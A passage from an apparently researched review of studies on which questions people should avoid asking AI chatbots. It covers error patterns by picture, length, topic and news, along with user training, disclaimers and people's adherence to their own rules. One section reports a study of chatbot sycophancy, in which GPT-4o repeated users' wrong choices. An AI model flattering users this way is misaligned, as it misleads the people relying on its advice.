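For all three models, more than half of the errors fall in a cluster containing only 14% of the questions. But the number of right answers a user would lose by avoiding that cluster varies widely. A person who kept picture questions away from Claude Opus 4.6 would give up fewer than five right answers for each error avoided, compared with 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

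Second-year medical students got 36% of the picture questions wrong, twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, the weakest of the three models. An average student would therefore be a poor alternative to the models on these questions. An experienced radiologist might well read a scan better than the models, so the rule could be worth having for someone who can consult a radiologist. The models may also do worse with a blurry phone photograph of a rash than with tidier multiple-choice questions.

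### Long jobs

Length is another warning sign that a user can see in advance. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft study from April, measured the damage when a model edits a document repeatedly. The researchers gave models pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference counts as damage. The researchers chained ten of these pairs, making 20 instructions, and tested 19 models on documents from 52 kinds of work.

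Every model did more damage as the number of instructions grew. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after two instructions and 71.5% after 20. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 96.8% to 80.9%. The damage was greater in longer documents. After 20 instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 59.9% on documents ten times as long.

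About 80% of the damage came from a few large failures, in which a document lost at least ten points in one round trip, even though the average scores fell slowly. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs. Users can therefore tell that a long job is risky, but not which step will go wrong. This is a better reason to keep a copy of the original and compare it with the result than to avoid using the model.

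A short trial is a poor test of whether a model can handle a long job. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two instructions, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20 they scored 48.3% and 64.1%. Models also generally did worse with recipes and fiction than with code. On files of Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with essentially no damage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 kinds of work.

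Laban and colleagues' test was severe because each model worked on its own earlier output and nobody reviewed it. We can infer little from their results about how models answer a single short question. Models have also improved. Among OpenAI's models, the score after 20 instructions rose from 14.7% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

### Does the topic predict the error?

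Most published rules are based on topic, and Stringham and colleagues tested whether a model's errors are concentrated in particular topics. They used 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 standards that describe the skill a pupil needs, and looked for standards on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such standards, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%.

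Topic-level failure patterns exist, but they differ between models. Someone who had learned to avoid the five bad topics for GPT-3.5-turbo and then switched to GPT-4o would have been avoiding at least four that no longer met the threshold. Even avoiding every bad topic for GPT-4o would have missed almost nine in ten of its errors, because those were scattered across topics where the model usually did well. A user who switched to another company's model might need more rules, since Claude 3 Sonnet had seven bad topics on the same problems.

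Finding such patterns is also hard. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problems that a model got wrong and asked it to describe what they had in common. Its descriptions scored between about 2.9 and 4.5 out of 5 for matching the known patterns, depending on the model and the set of questions. An ordinary user can work only from the handful of errors they have noticed.

A test with consumer questions also suggests that the subjects an AI answers badly vary between tools, even tools from the same company. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, and its experts marked the 228 answers. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, did better than Google's Gemini chatbot on law and health but worse on money and on consumer rights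 and travel. A rule such as "don't ask Google's AI about money" would therefore suit AI Overviews better than Gemini, but many people would not think of them as separate products.

Some of the errors Which? found had more to do with the wording of the question than with its topic. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free British savings account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. Only someone who didn't know the limit would make this mistake, and they would have no way to see that the question was risky. Laughlin also reports that all six tools gave answers about compensation for delayed flights that the experts thought too favourable to airlines.

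The largest test of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31%, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. The prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most people would not do, so the sourcing figure may not reflect ordinary use.

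With sourcing left out, the share of answers with a significant problem varied greatly from one question to another:

| Question | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

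"Be careful with figures that are still changing" is a better rule than "do not ask about the news", which would treat all six questions alike. The questions about the earthquake and the World Cup both ask for a number from the news, but the earthquake question had five times as many bad answers. The death toll was still being revised as reports came in, while the number of host countries was settled. Readers can often tell whether a story is still developing, so they can often apply the better rule. It would miss the question about Orbán, which is hard because the answer depends on interpretation.

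The choice of assistant made at least as much difference. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three had one in 30% to 37% of theirs. The assistants had also improved quickly. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

*AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an August test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They based their questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse. For questions like these, a person who uses a search engine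 instead of a chatbot may be choosing the weaker source, especially if they read only the summary at the top.

Chatbots can also mislead on the news without stating a falsehood. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that they can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement in ways that subtly support conspiracy theories. Checking the facts would not reveal this problem.

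### How people form rules of their own

People also work out where a chatbot can be trusted from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how they do this. The researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered another, and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

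For most pairs of questions picked at random, people saw no connection and kept their estimate. When they did see one, their reasoning was fairly predictable. A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change their minds, and a mistake on an easy question made them doubt the model on hard ones. People judge each other the same way, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at chemistry.

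Such reasoning can make a better model riskier to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user sees the first model fail at everything except arithmetic and uses it only for that. The same user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gets wrong answers to single-variable problems, so the second model gives this user a larger share of wrong answers than the first.

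The team then compared eight models with people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best. When errors counted so heavily that a user would want to be 99% sure, it came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model, which was much smaller. The gap is small, and the researchers estimated people's beliefs with a program trained on the survey, so the result is suggestive at most. All eight models are now long out of date, but the finding about how people generalise is likely to last longer than the ranking.

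People also commonly use difficulty as a guide, trusting the chatbot with easy questions and being wary of hard ones. This guide had some value in 2024. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested older models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. Within each subject, the models generally made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, but with few exceptions they also made errors on the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Yael Moros Daval, one of the researchers, says in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that there is no "safe zone" where people can trust the models to work perfectly.

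By late 2026, how difficult people found a question had become an even worse guide to whether AI would get it right. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematical and symbolic questions (76% right) and best on visual ones (84%). The order was reversed for models, which got 98% of the mathematical questions right and 83% of the visual ones. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 is a perfect reversal. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people but among those where models were least accurate.

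This reversal is strong partly because the team sought out questions on which a model's failure would be surprising. The people also answered a larger set of original questions than the final models did, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The German medical questions were not selected this way, and their result is milder. On text questions, difficulty for students and for models had a weak positive correlation of about 0.32.

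But a weak correlation is little help in practice. The first medical examination had 128 text questions that at most 30% of students got right, and 93 questions that at least two of the leading models got wrong. Only 12 questions were in both groups. GPT-5.4 missed only one of the 128 questions that students found hardest, so a student who didn't trust it with hard questions would have turned down help where it was most needed. Cirkel and colleagues asked five models to describe how the groups differed. For the second examination, the models' descriptions suggested that questions hard only for models tended to be about choosing the appropriate next step in a clinical situation. That pattern may be real, but few patients would recognise it in their own questions.

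If models fail where people don't expect it, an absurd mistake might put people off more than an understandable one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the rest saw it fail on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. Anyone who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price paid that price rather than their bid, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

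The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid $0.23 and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid $0.25, but this difference was not significant.

People responded to the number of errors, but not by much. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had just seen would have valued a try at $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five, a fall of $0.20. The actual bids fell by $0.06. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which takes effort and can go wrong. This may explain why bids were low after one error, but it doesn't obviously explain why they fell so little when there were more errors.

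Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's response to uneven capability depends on how well a tool's failures match their expectations and how clearly they can see where it fails. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a human's, but everyone knows what it can do. By the same reasoning, an avoidance rule does not have to agree with common sense as long as users can easily tell when it applies. They can tell this more easily for "take care with pictures" than for "take care with hard questions". The experiment does not settle the matter, because it did not compare its two error patterns, which were both easy to notice, with one that was hard to spot.

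### "Do not use it for maths"

Rules about what not to ask a chatbot can become outdated. The best example is the advice not to use one for mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues recall that early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183. They failed so regularly that nobody used them for addition, so nobody needed a rule against it. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more but might still get 3913 + 92 wrong, and rewording the question slightly could produce the right answer. People most needed a warning at this stage, because the models were good enough at addition that people were tempted to use them but still too unreliable to trust.

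Test results since then show how quickly the advice lost its force:

| Model | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Mathematics subjects in a standard set of exam questions | Wrong more than one time in three in every subject |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | School mathematics, 49 standards | Five standards at or above the one-in-three threshold |
| GPT-4o | The same school mathematics | One standard at or above it |
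| GPT-6.2 Astra | Easy mathematical and symbolic tasks, 40 families | All 16 answers right 98.3% of the time |

The first three rows are from Stringham and colleagues, and the last is from Kelly and colleagues. The questions differ, so the rows don't form a single scale, but the direction is clear. "Do not use it for maths" was an excellent rule for GPT-3.5-turbo on exam mathematics, with full coverage and a high error ratio. In the 2026 test, however, mathematical and symbolic tasks were the best category for most of the leading models.

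AI now also contributes to mathematics that no human had managed. Kelly and colleagues mention two results from the autumn of 2026: verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Because AI's abilities are uneven, these results alone would not show that a chatbot can split a restaurant bill. The score on easy tasks is better evidence for that.

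The old rule about mathematics still holds for some models and settings. Kelly and colleagues tested many models at several levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much text a model works through before it answers. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right 97.5% of the time at high effort but only 55.1% at low effort. GPT-6 Luna, a small and fast model, reached only 30% even at its highest setting. On visual tasks, extra effort hardly helped Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 66.8% at low effort and 69.9% at high. How well a chatbot handles mathematics now depends on which model someone is using and in which mode, and a person with a free account may not know either.

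Following an outdated rule against using chatbots for maths can add errors. When a chatbot got one problem in three wrong, almost any other method was better, including careful work on paper. Once it gets one in fifty wrong, working on paper will often be less accurate, though a calculator is still excellent for plain arithmetic. Avoiding the chatbot then does the most harm on problems that a calculator can't set up, such as working out which of two loans is cheaper.

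Outdated reasons for avoiding a question can also distract users from current ones. Engadget's list, as InternetUA summarised it in November 2026, still gave arithmetic errors as a reason to keep tax returns away from ChatGPT. Given a photograph of a tax form, a leading model is now probably more likely to misread a figure than to add the figures up wrongly. Comparing the numbers the chatbot has read with those on the form would catch that mistake, but a person worried about arithmetic might check only the total.

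News figures go out of date in the same way. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the finding that 45% of AI answers about the news had significant problems. The article dated the study to October 2025, but the assistants had produced the answers more than a year before July 2026. By the time the article appeared, one person in ten was using chatbots for news, according to a Reuters Institute survey it cites. Readers could easily have assumed that the 45% applied to the chatbots they were using.

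The rule about pictures may not last either. On visual tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right 30.5% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 62.4% of the time. OpenAI's best model improved from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who replaces the maths rule with a picture rule would need to note which model it applies to and test it again when the next version comes out.

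## Do training and warnings lead people to make fewer errors?

An accurate rule about which questions not to ask a chatbot prevents errors only if people learn it, recognise the questions it covers, follow it and find a better answer elsewhere. Researchers have tested some of these steps with lessons, workshops and on-screen warnings. They have found more evidence that people behave differently afterwards than that they get more answers right.

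### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, ran the most direct test. They taught people rules about when to rely on an AI model and then counted errors. They derived the rules from data in four steps:

1. Participants did a task alone and then with the AI's help. Their choices showed where people relied on the model when it was wrong or ignored it when it was right.
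2. An algorithm looked for groups of similar examples in which people would do better if they changed their habits. It judged similarity with an embedding, a kind of map on which a model places items with related content close together.
3. A language model wrote a short description of each group. The algorithm then looked for an example outside the group that fitted the description well and one inside that fitted it badly, and the language model rewrote the description to deal with both.
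4. Participants took a course with one lesson per group. They tried an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw the description, more examples and a recommendation to rely on the AI or ignore it. They repeated any lesson whose example they had got wrong.

In the second step, the algorithm searches for the groups with the largest gain:

gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the recommendation

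Suppose people make 12 errors on 40 examples and would make 7 if they ignored the AI. The gain is the difference, 5 errors. If they already ignored the AI on those examples, the gain would be zero, however badly the AI did. Coverage and error ratio describe only the model's errors, so they can't distinguish a useful rule from one people already follow. Gain also depends on how well people do without the AI, so it is a better guide to whether a rule is worth teaching.

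The team tried the course on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred street photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. Some participants also saw an on-screen recommendation whenever an example fell into one of the groups.

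| Share of right answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no course | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, course and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, on-screen recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic lights, the course cut errors from 22.8 to 17.4 per hundred pictures, a statistically significant drop of about a quarter. People who took the course used the AI more often, pressing the "Use AI Answer" button on 25.5% of pictures, compared with 16.5% for people who hadn't taken it. Without the course, people apparently relied on the AI too little.

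It is also unclear how much the rules contributed. Some of the descriptions were vague enough to fit almost any picture, such as one about city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signage. Another group of participants, who practised on examples with feedback but saw no descriptions or recommendations, scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this was not significantly better than no training, and suggest that their rules made the difference. But the two trained groups scored only 2.2 points apart, with standard errors of about 1.3 points on each score, so the gap could easily be chance, and practice with feedback may have produced much of the gain.

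The course had no effect on the exam questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot. On-screen recommendations without the course seemed to lower accuracy by five points, although the fall was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The recommendations also added about six seconds per question.

This is weaker evidence against teaching rules than it looks, because the people who skipped the course had already received something very like a set of rules. Everyone saw a card listing the AI's accuracy by subject, from 86% in psychology and sociology down to 44% in moral scenarios, 43% in machine learning and 42% in global facts. Suppose a person relied on the AI except in those last three subjects, where they answered alone and got 52.8% right, the average for people working unaided. If the questions were spread evenly over the 14 subjects, this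 would raise accuracy above the AI's own by

3/14 × (52.8 − 43) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

That comes to 75.0%, which is what people scored without the course. The estimate is rough, since people do better in some subjects than others, but it suggests the course could do little more to raise scores. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a two-point improvement.

Mozannar and colleagues offer another explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations sometimes included a statement that the question couldn't be answered from the information given, which warned people about that particular answer. Participants saw the AI's answer to every question, so the experiment tested whether they knew when to ignore an answer they had seen. Someone who follows an avoidance rule never sees the answer or any warning that comes with it.

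### Recognising a bad question without knowing the answer

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the choice of measure had affected the exam result. They repeated the exercise with the same automatically generated descriptions, but people did not have to answer the questions, only say whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain. Twenty participants judged 20 exam questions, learned the descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and judged the same questions again.

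Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average score rose by almost nine-tenths of the typical spread in scores (Cohen's d = 0.88), which researchers conventionally call a large effect. Some participants were still right only a quarter of the time after the lesson.

Both results can be true, because recognising that a model will probably fail doesn't supply the right answer. GPT-3.5-turbo got 42% of the global facts questions right. Someone who learns to distrust it on these questions, and who knows enough to get 52.8% right alone, will cut their errors from 58 to about 47 per hundred. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and guesses among four options will make about 75. Stringham and colleagues' measure counts both people as successes because it shows whether they learned the lesson. Whether the lesson prevents errors depends on the accuracy of whatever they use instead of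 the model.

Stringham and colleagues also point out that people may use a model they know is likely to be wrong, because they trust themselves even less. On the global facts questions, that would be the right choice for someone who can only guess, but it would count as a failure in a study that measured whether people followed the rule.

The subject-by-subject results show how a lesson can backfire:

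| Subject | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The descriptions mentioned global facts, mathematics and sociology, and people improved on all three. The descriptions did not mention moral scenarios, but people seem to have matched those questions to the description of sociology, at which the model was good. They expected the model to fail on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and only 3 times afterwards, although it got more than half of such questions wrong in Mozannar and colleagues' test. With statistics, people seem to have made the opposite mistake by applying a warning about quantitative questions too widely. They expected the model to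 succeed 16 times before the lesson and 10 times afterwards, and their judgements got worse.

Consumer lists, which also sort questions mostly by topic, can lead to the same kind of mistake. In an earlier experiment by some of Mozannar's team, people tried to work out for themselves where an AI was weak, and only half of them described the patterns correctly. Those who did performed significantly better at the task.

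The size of the improvement in Stringham and colleagues' study is doubtful. The sample was small and consisted of doctoral students in the researchers' own field and the students' friends. The researchers had first tried paid online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six to have understood the task. People who read a list of rules on their phones may be more like those workers, because they have nobody to explain the rules to them. Participants also saw the same questions twice, and the researchers describe no comparison group that did so without the lesson.

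The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and the right response was to recognise this. Nobody did so before the lesson, when they had not seen the descriptions, but people did so 63% of the time afterwards. If each person's 20 questions included all five, this change alone would have added about 16 percentage points to the average score. The reported gains were 11 points for participants with graduate-level computer science training and 20 points for the rest. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people learning what the lesson covered rather than where the model fails.

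### Teaching people how to ask

AI literacy courses usually aim to do more than teach people which questions to avoid. They explain how models work and go wrong, and are meant to make people better at asking questions and judging the replies.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then practised judging answers and rewriting questions on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help.

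Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of the suggestions left out information that the chatbot needed, and the pupils didn't know this. They could use the suggestion or write their own question, ask a follow-up, and then write a final answer in their own words.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a suggestion that lacked key information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
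| Used a complete suggestion | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete suggestion | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The workshop had a large effect on pupils' follow-up questions but only a small effect on their final scores. A randomly chosen pupil from the workshop group would outscore one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the workshop had made no difference. Even with a chatbot and two hours of training, pupils earned little more than half the marks.

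The workshop apparently made pupils more willing to act on their doubts, but it did not clearly improve their ability to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a complete suggestion with their own question than when they used the suggestion, while pupils who had attended it had no such drop. Advice that simply urges people to be suspicious may therefore lead those who don't know what a good question needs to reject a good one.

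Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable and did not measure the pupils' ability in science beforehand, so one group may have been stronger to begin with. That could easily produce a difference of one mark in 20, but the doubled rate of follow-up questions is harder to explain by timetabling. The study provides no evidence about avoidance, because the researchers deliberately left out deciding when not to use AI and checking facts against other sources. They also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short literacy course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

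Better questions may also fail to improve the outcome when a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied this tendency in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. They randomly divided 60 adults with little chatbot experience into two groups. Participants ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. They did this twice before training and twice after.

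Both groups watched a video about AI literacy that also mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear questions. The other learned techniques for countering flattery, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism and evidence.

The odds that GPT-4o repeated a person's wrong item in the same position were about three-quarters lower than in the group given general tips. But the model was no less likely to include the wrong item somewhere in its advice. An item that a person wrongly ranked second, for example, would more often come back in fourth place, even though it didn't belong on the list. People's final rankings did not improve significantly in either group.

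Even the change in position may be smaller than it looks. On a related measure, the mistakes of the group that learned the special techniques agreed more with the AI's to begin with, so some of the fall could be a return to the normal level. Both groups watched the literacy video, so the study can't show how the video compares with no training. The best predictor of how well people did at the end was how well they had done before talking to the AI.

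### Do warnings work?

Companies can display a disclaimer at almost no cost, without the hours a workshop takes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI answers that may be wrong, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods it covered.

The review separates three things that a warning might change: whether people are sceptical of an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. All 18 studies measured reliance, but by the reviewers' count only six examined checking and only two examined scepticism. When a warning fails, it is therefore often impossible to tell whether people missed it, noticed it but didn't check, or checked and failed to find the error, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

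In one randomised trial in the review, the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. The review also includes an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general but did not reduce the influence of a specific piece of AI-generated misinformation.

Blanchard and colleagues think warnings about specific weaknesses are more promising. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Mozannar and colleagues point out that Cabrera's team used simulated AI models and descriptions. The result suggests that people can use an accurate description of an AI's weaknesses, but such a description is hard to get for a real chatbot.

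None of the 18 studies varied the topic to see whether people check answers about risky subjects more closely than answers about other subjects. Studies of medical questions, for example, usually included only medical questions. So this research hasn't tested the assumption behind most consumer lists, that naming medicine or law will make people careful where they need to be.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, examine a disclaimer's effects in more detail. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For a quarter of them, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the AI might not know their full situation.

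The researchers measured how well people chose which advice to take with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice people followed ÷ share of bad advice people followed

They counted only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, as they would if they chose at random. Suppose people follow 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If a warning lowers these rates to 45% and 30%, people make fewer mistakes through overreliance, but the ratio is still 1.5 because they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

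On the logic questions, the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly. Two more elaborate methods, highlighting uncertain words and making people work out the recommended answer for themselves, did not. On the jars, the disclaimer made people give the advice less weight. It made no significant difference to accuracy on either task. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% with advice. They could have reached 62.1% by choosing the right answer whenever either their own answer or the advice was correct.

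Bo and colleagues deliberately made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong, which makes a general reluctance to follow advice look less harmful than it would be with a current chatbot. One warning lowers the share of good advice that people follow from 60% to 45%, and the share of bad advice from 40% to 30%. If 50 of 100 pieces of advice are good, people give up 7.5 good pieces and avoid 5 bad ones. If 95 are good, they give up about 14 good pieces to avoid half a bad one. As chatbots become more accurate, warnings that only make people hesitate do more harm, so warnings increasingly need to help people tell good advice from bad.

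The disclaimer was also tested under more favorable conditions than most real ones. Participants saw it only four times, each time directly below the advice and after they had already worked on the problem. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every day, and suggest showing it mainly to new users or when errors are most likely.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that disclaimers can do harm because people take them as a sign of honesty and become overconfident. The study's 52 participants rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. On average, they rated their trust in the texts at 3.94 out of 5 and the likelihood that the texts were correct at 4.04.

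These results do not support the claim. High trust in an accurate text is not overconfidence, and Todkar did not measure whether the texts were accurate or whether people made errors. Supporting the claim would also require a comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, which Todkar does not report.

The study's main measure of disclaimers is also weak. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for the bold version, 3.26 for the banner, 3.23 for the small version and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The differences between the versions were not significant. Participants who saw no disclaimer still reported moderate influence, so the ratings are poor evidence of how much the disclaimers influenced those who did see one.

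The comments give some support to the idea that a disclaimer can increase trust. One participant wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which gave them more confidence. That reaction would be worth testing with wrong answers, as Bo and colleagues did. The evidence so far suggests that general disclaimers change little, and Todkar's study gives no good reason to think they make matters worse.

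### Do people keep to their own rules?

People who know which questions to avoid may ask them anyway. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared what people say they would do with what they actually do, as part of three studies with 2,691 participants. One group read descriptions of tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with AI. A different group did the tasks, with a chatbot available directly below the answer box.

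| Tasks | Would choose AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

The tasks were simple even in their harder versions, and all took less than five minutes. They included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a thank-you message. For a few tasks, about 2% of people said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% did.

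If both groups had the same intentions, people used AI for at least 14 of every 67 tasks that they would have planned to do alone, or about one in five. The share would be higher if some people who planned to use AI did not use it. With lapses at this rate, people would keep to an avoidance rule on about four-fifths of the questions that they recognise as covered by it. If they recognise two-thirds of the covered questions, they would follow the rule on only 53% of all the questions it covers.

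That calculation goes beyond the evidence, because Yu and colleagues did not test avoidance advice. Nobody told participants that the AI was unreliable or asked them to promise anything. Stating a preference for doing a sum alone is a much weaker commitment than resolving never to ask a chatbot about medicines. The study also compared groups, so it can't show that any individual went against their stated preference. And the researchers counted a person as using AI if they typed even one prompt, including people who were only curious or wanted to check an answer they already had.

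The researchers' explanation is that people expect AI to save more time than it does. In the second study, people predicted that AI would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier versions, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone, largely because of the time spent writing the prompt. Someone who thinks a chatbot will save a minute is constantly tempted to make an exception to a rule against using it, and a rule based only on accuracy won't correct that belief.

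Using the chatbot also led people to use it more. In the third study, the researchers had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for the next two. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Starting alone didn't make people use AI any less than people who had done no earlier tasks. The choice came immediately after the first tasks, and nobody knows whether these results would hold the next day.

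Someone who had resolved to do tasks like these without a chatbot, and then gave in, would probably have made slightly fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues were mainly interested in time and effort, but in the second study they randomly assigned people to work alone or with AI. Before comparing the two groups, they removed incorrect and low-quality answers, which made up 4.74% of the answers from people working alone and 2.32% of those from people using AI.

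## What do people lose when they do not ask?

A person who avoids asking a chatbot, even one that is often wrong, may miss a right answer or get a worse one from somewhere else. Deciding what to ask also takes effort, as does checking the replies. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks much better than others.

### Right answers that students ignored

In autumn 2023, students at an American university took short quizzes in mathematics, science, economics and public health with help from GPT-4. They had worked through problems with other students for the first eight weeks of term, and the chatbot now replaced those peers in half-hour sessions. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, sorted 315 of the conversations by the quality of the chatbot's advice, whether the student followed it, and whether their final answer was right.

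| ChatGPT's advice | Followed, answer right | Followed, answer wrong | Ignored, answer right | Ignored, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant (212) | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Right but beside the point (47) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong (56) | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

The paper gives two different counts of the cases in which students followed correct but irrelevant advice and then failed, 46 in a note and one in a table. The 46 must be a mistake, because the counts add up to 315 only if the figure is one.

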